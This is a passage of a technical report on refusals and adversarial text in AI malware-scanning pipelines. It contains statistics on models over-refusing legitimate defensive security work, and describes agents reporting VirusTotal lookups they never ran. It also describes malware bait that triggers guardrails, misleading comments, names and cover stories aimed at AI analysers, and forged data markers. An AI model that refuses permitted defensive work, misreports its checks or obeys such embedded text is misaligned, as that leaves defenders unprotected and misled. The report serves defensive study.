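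The figure of 34.3% for malware analysis is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that searches replies for typical refusal phrases. One of these is "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. They also had people check 200 replies. The program had labelled 50% of these as refusals, the reviewers labelled 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that the program wrongly labelled 35 replies as refusals and missed five real ones. If the same error rates applied to malware analysis, the true refusal rate there would be about 26%, which would still be a serious problem for a scanner.

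#### Does it help to state one's authorisation?

In this study, users who explained that they belonged to a defending team got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the explanation marks the request as sensitive, or that it resembles the false claims attackers use to get around safety rules.

The evidence that statements of authorisation make models more likely to refuse is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. Students may have been more likely to mention their authorisation when their request looked dangerous. To test this, the researchers removed the statements and asked again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting only the requests that the models had refused, and the models might have answered some of those on a second attempt without any change.

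The study's refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests that contained both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, so the models refused about five.

The competition also differs from an automated pipeline because some students asked for tools that an attacker could use, such as a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. Refusing to write such a program is easier to defend than refusing to explain a suspicious file. Campbell and colleagues warn that a system prompt describing an agent as an authorised security tool might increase refusals, but they tested statements by users, not system prompts. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a separate summary of the work, reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when a user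 described damage that had already occurred.

#### Newer models

Models released after 2024 still refuse some tasks. In August 2026 Cisco Talos published a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI models on a log-review task. The models received 80,054 simulated log records and had to judge whether the data were real or synthetic. Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of the main comparison because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early tests, even though Talos was using an account with relaxed safeguards for recognised security professionals.

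The 2024 models refused none of the students' requests for log analysis. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the Talos result shows that a newer, more capable model can be less available for defensive work. The figure of 21 in 31 may already be out of date, since Pogorelec reports that the later Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests in early tests.

Talos also found that asking a model to reason for longer could make a usable answer less likely. Claude Sonnet 5 had no blocks or refusals at the low and medium settings, one at the high setting, four at the next and five at the maximum. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the required format at the low and medium settings, but failed to do so in 10 of 27 attempts at the high setting and 15 of 29 at the maximum. A team that increases the reasoning effort to catch more malware may therefore also get more missing answers.

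A real incident caused similar problems in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company wanted to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) reports that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours and says this would usually take days.

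### Has a refusal ever caused a breach?

There seems to be no documented breach caused by a model refusing to examine a file. Researchers have found bait in real malware and have seen models refuse in tests and during an investigation, but nobody has yet shown that a company's scanner received a baited file, returned no verdict and let the malware in.

In the Hugging Face case, which is sometimes cited in this debate, the refusals came after the break-in, so they made the investigation harder but did not help the intruders get in. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts had helped to discover the attack. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* says the change of model delayed the response, though Hugging Face gives no figure for the time lost.

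Raj reports that data stolen by Hades began to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account within 20 minutes of the release of the six packages, but doesn't link any of the thefts to an AI scanner that failed. The malware runs as soon as a developer's program loads one of these packages, and many developers install packages without asking a language model about them first.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because a pipeline that records a refusal as a successful call leaves little evidence for investigators. They might establish that a malicious package got in but never learn that a scanner had received it earlier and returned nothing. For now, the case for the risk is a plausible sequence of steps, most of which researchers have observed separately.

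### The dispute over strict guardrails

Talos argues in *The Safety Penalty* that the guardrails of commercial models now burden defenders more than attackers. An attacker can choose an open model with few restrictions or remove the safety training from one. A security team that depends on a commercial model has to accept the provider's filters, including changes it didn't ask for. Talos adds that commercial models once reasoned enough better than open ones to make the filters worth tolerating, but that open models have closed most of that gap. It wants security teams to set their own limits on what their models may do.

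Cisco Talos accepts that a provider's filters make sense for ordinary business use, and it doesn't want to abolish guardrails. In a later newsletter, it agrees that a person should take over when an agent meets a refusal, but warns that an attacker can use the time this takes to complete the attack. Hugging Face likewise says that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

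Another objection is that attackers can rely on filters to stop an analysis. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quoted Socket's account of the Hades bait on a widely read security blog. One reader, Clive Robinson, commented that there will always be some text that triggers a guardrail during analysis but has no effect when the program runs. When Schneier posted the item again six days later, Robinson added that such text doesn't have to be in a comment, since a model also reads variable names. If Robinson is right, providers can't solve the problem by adjusting their filters, because a filter that blocks a subject more reliably also gives attackers a more reliable way to stop an analysis.

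The argument for strict guardrails is that models could do harm without them. Campbell criticises refusals but still calls a model that readily explains how to write ransomware an obvious and serious risk. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* also reports a Talos finding that models seem especially easy to trick with harmful requests disguised as security testing. Providers therefore have good reason to distrust users who say they are authorised, even though this also affects honest analysts.

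Providers can't always recognise an attack from a single request. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes a method for deciding which security requests a model should refuse, based on what each would contribute to defence and to attack. Irregular concedes that the method may miss attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. To stop them, a provider may have to block some requests that look innocent on their own.

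Providers also face political pressure. On 12 June 2026, four days after the attackers released the six Hades packages, the US government ordered Anthropic to take down its newest models. teiss' *From manual triage to machine speed investigations* (2026) says the reason seemed to be a reported way to bypass Fable 5's guardrails. A provider in that position risks far more from a filter that is too weak than from one that is too strict for malware analysts.

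Much of this dispute is about hacking requests, and settling it would not stop the bait in Hades or GuardBreaker from working, because those files ask about biological or nuclear weapons. A provider might relax its hacking filters for a verified security company, but it has little reason to relax its weapons filters. The filter would have to recognise that the request is part of a file under examination to let the analysis continue. An attacker could try to exploit that exception by presenting a real request for weapons instructions as malware.

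The security team can still decide what happens after a refusal. If the pipeline fails closed, a strict guardrail delays the analysis but doesn't let the malware in. But at the rate Talos saw with Fable, about two thirds of attempts would need another model or a person to do the work. ESET also warns that attackers might deliberately steer AI agents towards actions that require human review and exploit the delay.

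## Preparing the file before a model reads it

The evidence builder can remove much of this hostile text before a model or a guardrail receives it. If it removes a request for weapons instructions, for example, that request can't trigger the guardrail's filter. But the builder may also remove something the model needs, and attackers can target the preparation itself.

The most detailed measurements come from *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool of the same name that prepares JavaScript files for a model. The tool first decodes hidden code, because later steps can't analyze code that is still hidden. In June 2026, for example, attackers compromised a package with over 100,000 weekly downloads and stored their code in it as a list of more than 1.3 million numbers. CASHEWS decodes a file in up to 20 rounds because one layer often hides another. Some layers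 can be decoded only by running part of the hostile file, which CASHEWS does in a sandbox with strict limits. Using such tools also adds a risk, because according to ESET's *GuardBreaker*, attackers could in some cases hijack an AI agent's calls to unpackers and deobfuscators to deliver and run malware.

### Stripping comments

Removing comments doesn't change what a script does. It would have deleted the weapons request in the UAC-0099 script and the first 99 lines of the Hades file, while leaving the Hades malware on line 101. The evidence builder needs a parser that knows the language's grammar, because the characters that open a comment can also occur inside a string. In JavaScript, two slashes open a comment but also appear in most web addresses, so a crude search-and-delete could remove the address that receives the stolen data.

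Cloudflare recommends removing comments as a trivial but highly effective step, but it published no test of this. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested it in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, using models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. Removing comments and preprocessor lines (instructions to the compiler) stopped every attack that relied on them, but did nothing against misleading names or code that never runs. It also changed the results on untampered code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, correctly flagged 1,685 vulnerable functions instead of 1,552. Ordinary comments had therefore been influencing the verdicts, so a team that starts removing them should measure its miss and false alarm rates again.

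Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) reject removing all comments, because earlier research found that comments help models detect flaws. Their study is also called *ALIBI*, but it is separate from the malware study by Choi and colleagues. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had another model delete only the comments that the visible code couldn't confirm, and fewer than 3% of the hostile comments got through. When they only told the detectors to distrust comments, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on three of the four systems. The comparison favors the filter, because the attacker could refine the comments against the instruction but not against the filter.

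The case for keeping comments is weaker in malware triage. A comment in legitimate code may explain what a faulty function was supposed to do, but a malware author has little reason to explain the code truthfully. Removing all comments also avoids exposing a second model to any bait in them.

Stripping comments doesn't help with compiled programs, because the compiler has already discarded them. Readable text in a compiled program comes from strings and from metadata such as the product name and version. The false product description in the attack by Choi and colleagues was text of this kind. The evidence builder can't delete all of it, because strings also contain the server addresses, file paths and commands that reveal malware. It can check whether any code refers to a string, but this check can miss strings in programs that calculate where their strings are, and an attacker could add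 a pointless reference to make the text look used.

The evidence builder should store whatever it removes, with its position in the original file, where rules and analysts can read it but the model can't. Fetterman could trace the FRUITSHELL comment through other scripts only because the comment was still available to search for. The pipeline should also keep an untouched copy of the sample, because signatures are matched against the original bytes.

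### Neutralising names

A malware author can give a password-stealing function a harmless name. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes the risk that a model will then confidently conclude that the function is safe. Models trained to reason step by step were less easily misled. Cloudflare recommends replacing variable names with neutral ones such as "variable1". The names of system functions have to stay, because they determine what the program does.

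Removing names from the code also removes honest ones, which help a model understand it. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on the same code with its original names, neutral names and names borrowed from unrelated code. The models generally did worse as the names became less informative, and their answers often followed the misleading names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing names even made models worse at predicting the result of running a program, although the result doesn't depend on the names.

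Neither study measured malware verdicts, so it's unclear whether neutral names would prevent more misses than they cause. CASHEWS replaces only very long names, which an attacker could use to fill the context window.

If a pipeline neutralises names, it should do so after decoding. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small physics program with wrong names, such as "attraction" for a force that pushes objects apart. The model corrected such names in readable code, but when they were in an encoded table, it decoded them and kept them in all 12 runs, including three where the prompt warned that the names might be adversarial. It often described the calculation correctly next to the wrong name, so a wrong name doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong verdict. This was a case study by one person, using two programs and mainly one model.

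### Separating libraries and splitting large files

Library code makes up much of the text in the very large scripts that Cloudflare's models tended to miss. CASHEWS recognises the output of six common bundling tools and extracts each module as a separate, numbered unit. A scanner can then reuse its verdict on any module it has already examined in another package. It should match modules by their exact code rather than by name, because the attackers behind Shai-Hulud published infected versions of genuine packages.

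When a file is still too long, CASHEWS splits it at boundaries in the program's structure. It also shortens long strings and tries to remove code that has no connection to sensitive operations, such as sending data or running commands. If the file is still too large for the model, the scanner can send only the three units with the most sensitive operations and data sources.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested this on 512 large files, 166 of them malicious. They counted a file as benign if the scanner couldn't process it, as a pipeline that fails open would. The table shows the miss rates for a simple scanner that asks the model for one judgement per input.

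| Model | Original file | Prepared file | Prepared file, or its top three units if too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 36.7% | 27.7% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% | 24.1% | 15.7% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from files that the models couldn't take in before. Preparing the files removed about 46 misses across the three models. A separate comparison of verdicts on the same inputs before and after preparation found 27 corrected misses and 18 new ones. If that comparison covers the files that fitted both times, as seems likely from the numbers, preparation did little for files the models could already read.

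The top-three option let the simple scanner give a verdict on every file, but it left some files partly unread. Files with extractable units contained 83 modules on average, though half had no more than one. In some cases, the malicious unit ranked fourth and went unread. The evidence builder should therefore record every part's position, size and fingerprint, whether a model received it, and what the model answered.

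Sending every part to a model has a drawback too, because each part is another chance for a false alarm. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and these errors are independent, a harmless file with 83 parts has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm. Reusing verdicts on known libraries would lower this chance. Splitting can also hide a connection between parts, for instance if one collects passwords and another sends data. CASHEWS partly addresses this by having the model read a shortened main file together with the verdicts on the selected units.

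Shortening and removing code can also discard the malware. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the design could place malicious code where the tool will cut it. CASHEWS keeps the original code if it finds no sensitive operation or if the analysis becomes too complex. For these and similar reasons, it skipped the removal step on nearly three quarters of the large files.

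Preparation takes a median of 30 seconds for large files and about three minutes for the largest. Applying it to the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them small, raised the miss rate of GPT-5.6 Luna in a more elaborate scanner from 9.5% to 13.1%. A pipeline should therefore probably reserve the heavier steps for large files.

### Marking the sample as data

Just before the model call, the evidence builder puts markers around the sample, and the system prompt instructs the model to treat everything between them as untrusted evidence. These markers are the only comments left in CASHEWS's output. The macOS.Gaslight backdoor imitated such markers, so an attacker can exploit a fixed marker once they know its form. A new random marker for each sample is harder to forge. Markers do not prevent a guardrail from reacting to a forbidden subject in the sample.

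Describing the job as security work may also make a model refuse it. Guzmán Lorenzo counted no refusals in five ordinary runs of the harmless physics program, but five out of five when the prompt framed the job as security work. The count relied on keywords that included "malware", so it may have included replies that only discussed malware, although a manual check of ten runs found no errors.

Choi and colleagues measured how much a warning helps against a false product description. In a revised system prompt, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the attacker controls a file's strings, section names and metadata, and that the model should verify any claims the file contains about itself. The prompt didn't mention cover stories. They ran the old and new prompts at the same time on the same 35 malicious files.

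| Verdict | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

The warning prevented 14 benign verdicts and caused none, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001). But 15 of the 35 malicious files still passed as benign. The test included no harmless files, so it couldn't measure whether the warning makes a model flag more harmless software.

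### Claims and verified facts

Choi and colleagues conclude that the evidence builder should do some of the checking itself. A string that names a vendor is only a claim, because anyone can type it, but ordinary software can verify a code signature with cryptography. A valid signature establishes that whoever holds the vendor's signing key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since.

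The evidence builder can attach one of three states to each statement: verified, unverified or contradicted. Suppose a Windows program presents itself as a security tool from a company called Vendor A. Its record might look like this:

| Statement | Source | Result of the check | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program imports a screen-capture function | Import table | The parser found the function there | Verified |
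| Vendor A made the program | Version field | No signature or other proof of origin | Unverified |
| The program carries Vendor A's signature | Text string | The file has no signature | Contradicted |
| It captures the screen only to test itself | Text string | No check available | Unverified |

A contradicted claim should make a file look more suspicious. An unverified claim shouldn't make it look safer, but it isn't a sign of malware in itself, since many small developers don't sign their programs. Choi and colleagues also suggest comparing the vendor's name with the name on the certificate, and the file's name, size and version format with those of the real product. For Linux programs, the evidence builder could check the package's origin and build identifiers.

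The model then receives facts and claims in separate fields. The record could also replace the original wording with a short label, such as "claims to be a security product: unverified", so that the model would not see the attacker's persuasive prose.

A verified origin doesn't prove that a file is harmless, because an attacker can steal a signing key or insert malicious code before the vendor signs the program. Shai-Hulud similarly exploited publishers' accounts.

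Choi and colleagues did not test a full pipeline with these checks, because their evidence builder doesn't produce verified fields. The approach addresses the weakness they found, but nobody yet knows how many of the remaining 15 files it would catch.

### Instructions as a warning sign

Text addressed to an AI analyser can help a defender find malware, because someone writing an ordinary script has no reason to tell a model that it needn't analyse the script.

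*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a free toolkit from Talos that looks for signs of AI use in a file's metadata, extracted strings and sandbox results, without downloading the file. One of its filters finds text aimed at AI analysis systems. CAIRN sorts its findings into three tiers. The lowest means only that something related to AI is present, the middle adds signs of how the file uses or targets AI, and the highest identifies a known malware family. Text meant to evade analysis belongs to the middle tier, so a match doesn't by itself identify the file as a particular piece of malware.

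In the later Talos survey, Fetterman goes further and argues that such text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable", because a model can be influenced only by text it can read. The text must be plaintext when the model reads it, but not necessarily in the file on disk. An attacker can encode a string that the evidence builder later decodes, and a search of the original file would miss it. The pipeline can fix this by searching again after each round of decoding and once more just before it calls the model.

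That wouldn't catch everything, because a model may decode the data itself. Claude had no tools in Guzmán Lorenzo's 12 runs, yet it recovered the wrong names from the encoded table. Those were only names, but an instruction might reach a model the same way, without appearing as readable text in its input.

The argument's other weakness is that readable text can still be hard to recognise as hostile. An early version of the cover story by Choi and colleagues explained particular system functions by name, and some models identified it as an excuse written for reverse engineers. The final version avoided that pattern and read like ordinary product documentation. It was in plain text, but a search for commands or for phrases addressed to an AI would have found nothing, because it contained neither.

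Fetterman's claim is easier to defend for the kind of malware in the survey, which embeds explicit instructions. But Talos found its samples partly by searching for such instructions in readable text, so the collection can't show how often attackers successfully hide them.

#### Legitimate files with instructions for AI

Legitimate software also increasingly contains text for language models. Many projects include instruction files for coding agents, AI applications contain their own system prompts, and security tools include examples of prompt injection for testing. Cloudflare warns against flagging legitimate AI applications just because their documentation or instructions are excessive. Some developers may even want to prevent models from analyzing their code. *Acoda* (2026) proposes protecting software with text that makes models refuse to analyze it, so even text written to trigger a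 refusal doesn't prove that a file is malware.

Few files are known to carry hostile text of this kind, so even a low rate of false alarms could far outnumber the real cases. If one in 10,000 of the two million files VirusTotal receives each day were harmless but matched the search, there would be 200 false alarms a day, compared with Talos's 84 confirmed samples in about a year and a half. Even if the real number of hostile files is several times higher, a rule that blocked every match would still mostly block harmless files.

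A match is better used as a reason to escalate, and the next check can compare the matched text with the code. An instruction file that tells a coding agent how to run a project's tests is consistent with the project around it. FRUITSHELL's comment about prime numbers contradicts its code, which is much stronger evidence than the comment alone.

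## Recognising a missing answer and treating it as a failed check

Good preparation makes missing answers rarer, but some calls will still end in a refusal, a timeout or a broken reply. The pipeline then needs a rule for samples it has not finished checking. The usual rule in computer security, which is much older than language models, is to treat an unfinished check as a failed one.

### Fail-safe defaults

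Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless a condition for allowing it is met. They argue that a design mistake in such a system will usually shut out someone who should get in, and that person will complain. In a system that allows access by default, a mistake will usually let in someone who should have stayed out, and perhaps nobody will notice.

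When a check doesn't complete, a malware scanner can fail open and release the file, or fail closed and hold it. It can fail open even if nobody deliberately wrote a rule to release unchecked files. If the scanner marks every file as clean at the start and changes the label only when a model answers "malicious", a refusal, a crash or an empty reply leaves the file marked as clean.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses, lists this flaw as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely". It also falls under a new category in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) says the category covers software that fails to prevent an unusual situation, notice it or respond to it properly. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* counts 24 weaknesses in the category and says that many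 of them were previously seen as only code quality problems. An AI scanner can fail in all three ways: it can accept a file that is too large for the model, mistake a refusal for a completed check, and release a file after an error.

### Nine kinds of missing answer

| Missing answer | How software detects it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | The call succeeds, but the reply contains no valid verdict | Ask a different model |
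| Block by the provider | The response has a refusal or block code | Discard any partial reply and ask a different model |
| Empty reply | The call succeeds, but there is no text | Correct the request and try once more |
| Cut-off reply | The provider reports that the reply reached a length limit | Try once more with a higher limit |
| Invalid format | A parser rejects the reply, or the label isn't a permitted one | Try once more |
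| Timeout or server error | The pipeline's own timer runs out, or an error code arrives | Wait, then try once more |
| Abstention | The verdict is "unknown" | Send the sample to a further check |
| Part of the file unread | The parts the model received don't match the evidence builder's list | Send the missing parts |
| A check the model reports but never ran | The reply relies on a lookup, but the log has no matching call and result | Discard the verdict and run the lookup |

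If the second attempt also fails, the sample goes to a further check. Cohen recommends following a refusal with static analysis, a sandbox run or human review.

Searching for typical phrases is an unreliable way to detect refusals in prose. In the study of student cyber defenders, such a search wrongly counted many helpful replies as refusals. A pipeline can avoid this problem by looking for a valid verdict and treating any other reply as a missing answer, whatever its wording.

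Abstentions are easy to detect, but many pipelines do nothing about them. Choi and colleagues ranked the four possible verdicts by the response each one triggers, and put "unknown" just above "benign" and below "suspicious" because analysts take no immediate action on an abstention. An attacker who turns "malicious" into "unknown" therefore gains almost as much as one who turns it into "benign". The ranking describes how security teams usually work, and a team can change it by sending unknown samples to the same further checks as suspicious ones.

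#### Asking for the verdict

The reply format affects how many missing answers the pipeline can recognise. Providers can force a model's reply to follow a fixed structure, called a schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values. If the schema allows only "benign" and "malicious", a model that received only filler text still has to choose one. The schema should include "unknown", and the system prompt should explain when to use it.

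OpenAI's models also produce the fields in the order the schema lists them. If the verdict comes first, a cut-off reply may contain "benign" without the analysis that should support it, and a lenient parser might accept it. Putting the verdict last means that a reply cut off during the analysis contains no verdict.

Several recent Claude models may refuse a prompt simply because it asks for their internal reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "reasoning" field in a structured reply as a common cause. Choi and colleagues' malware analyser asked for a short reasoning trace, so this is a realistic risk for similar pipelines. Anthropic advises asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind the result. It doesn't recommend switching models after such refusals, because the customer needs to change the prompt.

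### What the providers return

Each major provider reports why a model stopped, but the fields and their values differ. The table shows the main fields and values for a reply without tool calls.

| Provider and interface | Complete reply | Refusal or block | Cut-off reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages | `end_turn` | `refusal` | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` |
| OpenAI, Responses | `completed` | A refusal item in the reply, or `incomplete` with the reason `content_filter` | `incomplete` with the reason `max_output_tokens` |
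| Google, generateContent | `STOP` | No reply and a block reason, or `SAFETY` | `MAX_TOKENS` |

A reply needs a value from the second column to count as an answer, but that value alone isn't enough. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a Claude model that refuses in ordinary prose still ends its turn normally. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* also describes empty replies that end with `end_turn`, typically after the model has received a tool's output. One cause is software that adds its own text directly after the output. An agent that decompiles a program and comments on the result before passing it on could get an empty reply this way. Sending the empty reply back to the model unchanged doesn't help.

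HTTP status codes don't reveal refusals either. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the API returns code 200, which means success. In a batch, the refused item is labelled `succeeded`. Anthropic notes that monitoring error rates won't detect these refusals and recommends counting them separately.

According to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, Gemini returns no candidate replies if there is a problem with the prompt, and puts the explanation in a separate feedback field. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists four specific reasons for a block: safety, prohibited content, a blocklist of terms, and "other". Software that reads only the replies finds nothing and may carry on. This happened in the code editor Zed, where a blocked Gemini request gave the user no feedback. The fix, recorded in *language_models*, took 18 lines of code. The same bug in a scanner that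 fails open would release the file.

These interfaces also change. Google has made the newer Interactions API the default for Gemini, although the old interface still works (The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*). Google's *Gemini Interactions API* describes a status field with values such as `INCOMPLETE`. A program that looks for the old block field in the new response might not find it and might therefore conclude that there was no block.

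Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, a pipeline should therefore accept only a short list of stop reasons that mean a complete reply and reject everything else, including values its developers have never seen. Anthropic's sample code instead handles five special cases and treats any other stop reason as a normal reply, returning an empty string if there is no text. That's reasonable for a chatbot but dangerous in a scanner. The pipeline should also save the provider's raw response, because at least one client library, documented in docs.rs' *Enum StopReason*, converts unfamiliar values to "Other" and discards the original value.

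#### Automatic fallback

Anthropic can retry a refused request on another Claude model within the same call. This fallback applies only to refusals by a safety classifier, and the customer still receives server errors. It will often produce an answer where there would have been none, but it can also hide the refusal. The customer receives one response with a normal stop reason, and only a marker in the reply and an entry in the usage record show that the first model declined. For about an hour, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model, and those replies don't have the marker.

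The second model may be less capable than the first, so a team may believe that its best model is examining the most suspicious files when a weaker one is. But the response names the model that answered, so the pipeline can reject verdicts from any model the team hasn't tested on malware. Customers can also choose up to three fallback models.

If a block interrupts a reply, Anthropic advises discarding the partial text. That is right when the partial reply leans towards "benign". But in a case Cohen observed, a guardrail interrupted Claude after its analysis had already noted the hidden code. A pipeline could keep such text for the analyst who examines the file next, as long as it never uses the text to clear the file.

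Security teams can also apply for accounts with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* says all users can review code and triage security alerts, but treats malware analysis separately and offers verified professionals three levels of access. OpenAI records in each response which of its cyber access programmes applied. This value is worth logging because a background process running on an ordinary account may get more refusals than the main scanner.

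#### Input that disappears before the model reads it

The evidence builder's list shows what the pipeline sent, but the provider may shorten the input afterwards. OpenAI has a setting for input that exceeds the context window. According to RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::Responses::Response::Truncation*, the API rejects the request with an error by default, but with `auto` it drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. If the pipeline sent the sample in several messages, `auto` may drop the first parts, and the model can still return a well-formed verdict on the rest.

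One developer reported in March 2026 that `auto` shortened any input above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models in use (*Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*). This is a single forum post, but it shows why a scanner should keep the default, since an error is easier to notice than a shortened input. The pipeline can also compare its own estimate of the input's length with the token count the provider reports.

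### Checks that never ran

An AI agent can also report the result of a check it never ran. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, warns that a model may call a malicious file clean because it described a VirusTotal lookup instead of performing one. The reply has the right format and a normal stop reason, so checking those won't catch the problem.

Elastic tests for this when it compares models for its security agent. It plants a simulated attack in a working system, gives each model the same 21 tasks, and records every tool call with its parameters and result. Several tasks involve looking up a file's fingerprint on VirusTotal. Elastic uses the fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by convention, so the correct result is always "malicious". In one published example, the model called the lookup tool and correctly reported that 65 engines had flagged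 the file.

Elastic says its tests also turn up models that state a verdict without any lookup, though it doesn't say how often. Such a verdict can be correct, because EICAR's fingerprint is so well known that a model may remember it from training, but the same model would have to guess with new malware. Elastic therefore caps an answer's score at 6 out of 10 if the model skipped a required tool call. A scanner should be stricter and treat a verdict without a lookup as a missing answer.

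The pipeline can require the model to list the tool results that support its verdict. An ordinary program then checks that each result exists, belongs to the sample being analysed and comes from a call that finished. The program needs to check the call's status as well as its presence, because OpenAI's tool records can have the status `failed` or `incomplete`. Anthropic also describes responses that contain a call to one of its own tools that hasn't run yet, and the only sign of this is the missing result.

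Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, handles a related failure, in which the model's output indicates a tool call but doesn't contain one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code prompts the model for the call up to two more times, then ends the turn with an error if the call is still missing.

When every sample needs a lookup, it's simpler to run it automatically than to let the model choose whether to run it. The evidence builder can query VirusTotal itself and pass on the result as a verified fact. It must also distinguish "no engine flagged this file" from "VirusTotal has never seen this file", because the second result isn't evidence that the file is safe.

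### From "unchecked" to "clear"

Each sample starts as "unchecked", and the download filter releases only samples marked "clear". If the scanner crashes halfway through, the sample is still "unchecked", so the filter does not release it.

```
state = "unchecked"
log = []                               # entries are added, never changed

for part in all_parts(sample):
    for attempt in planned_attempts(part):      # three at most
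        reply = ask(attempt, time_limit)
        add part, attempt and reply to log
        if usable(reply, part):
            stop trying this part

if any usable verdict is "malicious":
    state = "blocked"
else if every part has a usable verdict of "benign"
        and log has no refusal, block or abstention:
    state = "clear"
else:
    state = "held"                     # a further check must decide
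```

A reply is usable if it passes four tests:

- The stop reason is on the list of accepted values.
- The format is valid and the verdict is benign, suspicious or malicious.
- The model received the whole part.
- Every check that the reply relies on appears in the log with a result.

Whether to retry with the same model depends on the kind of failure. A timeout justifies another call, but Anthropic warns that resending a refused request to the same model will usually produce another refusal. It also recommends a separate retry limit for each request, because an agent and its helpers can produce several refusals in a single turn.

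The condition about refusals in the second test matters because retries give malware more chances to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses to examine a malicious file 80% of the time, calls it malicious 15% of the time and calls it benign 5% of the time. With one attempt, the file has a 5% chance of a benign verdict. If the pipeline allows three attempts and accepts the first answer, the chance rises to 12.2% (5% + 4% + 3.2%). If it retries until it gets an answer, the chance is 25%, because a quarter of the model's answers are benign. The procedure keeps the chance at 5%, because any refusal in the log prevents the sample from being marked "clear" without a further check.

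Other failures need some judgement. The procedure accepts the result of a second attempt after a timeout, a cut-off reply or a broken format, since these often have nothing to do with the sample. But Cloudflare's experiment with reassuring notices showed that a file can also cause garbled replies. If a team finds that broken replies are much more common for malware than for harmless files, it should add them to the list of failures that always require a further check.

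The log also helps the team notice problems that affect many samples. Anthropic suggests recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the gap between the two counts grows. To make such counts, a pipeline that uses several providers needs common names for the kinds of failure. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a single list of 11 stop reasons, including separate ones for refusals, filtered content and guardrails.

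### Why a refusal is evidence

A missing answer contains no verdict, but it can still be evidence about the sample. If models refuse to analyse malicious files more often than harmless ones, a refusal makes it more likely that the file is malicious, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more likely.

Suppose that 2% of samples are malicious, and that the model refuses 30% of malicious samples and 2% of benign ones. These numbers are invented for the example. Out of 10,000 samples, 200 are malicious and the model refuses 60 of them. It also refuses 196 of the 9,800 benign samples. That makes 256 refusals, of which 60 are for malicious files:

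0.30 × 0.02 / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.006 / 0.0256 ≈ 23%

The refusal raises the probability that the sample is malicious from 2% to 23%. Most refused samples are still harmless, so labelling them all as malware would be wrong. But a pipeline that fails open would release its riskiest group of files unchecked. It would miss 60 of the 200 malicious files, or 30%, even if the model correctly classified every file it examined.

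The result depends heavily on how often the model refuses harmless files. The next table keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Share of benign samples refused | Probability that a refused sample is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 55% |
| 2% | 23% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 2% |

In the last row, the model refuses malicious and benign files equally often, so a refusal isn't evidence of whether the sample is malicious. Neither is a timeout during a provider's outage. The file is still as likely to be malicious as any other unchecked sample, so it isn't safe to release.

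A team can estimate these rates from files already identified as harmless or malicious, and should do so separately for each kind of missing answer. The reason for a block may be especially informative. Anthropic's refusals include the policy area where possible, and the company says ordinary security work can trigger the "cyber" category. It reports few false positives for "bio", the category for biological harm. An invoicing program has no obvious reason to trigger that category, so a "bio" refusal would be a strong warning sign. It would be weaker evidence for biology packages like those in the Hades attack, because legitimate life science work can also trigger the filter.

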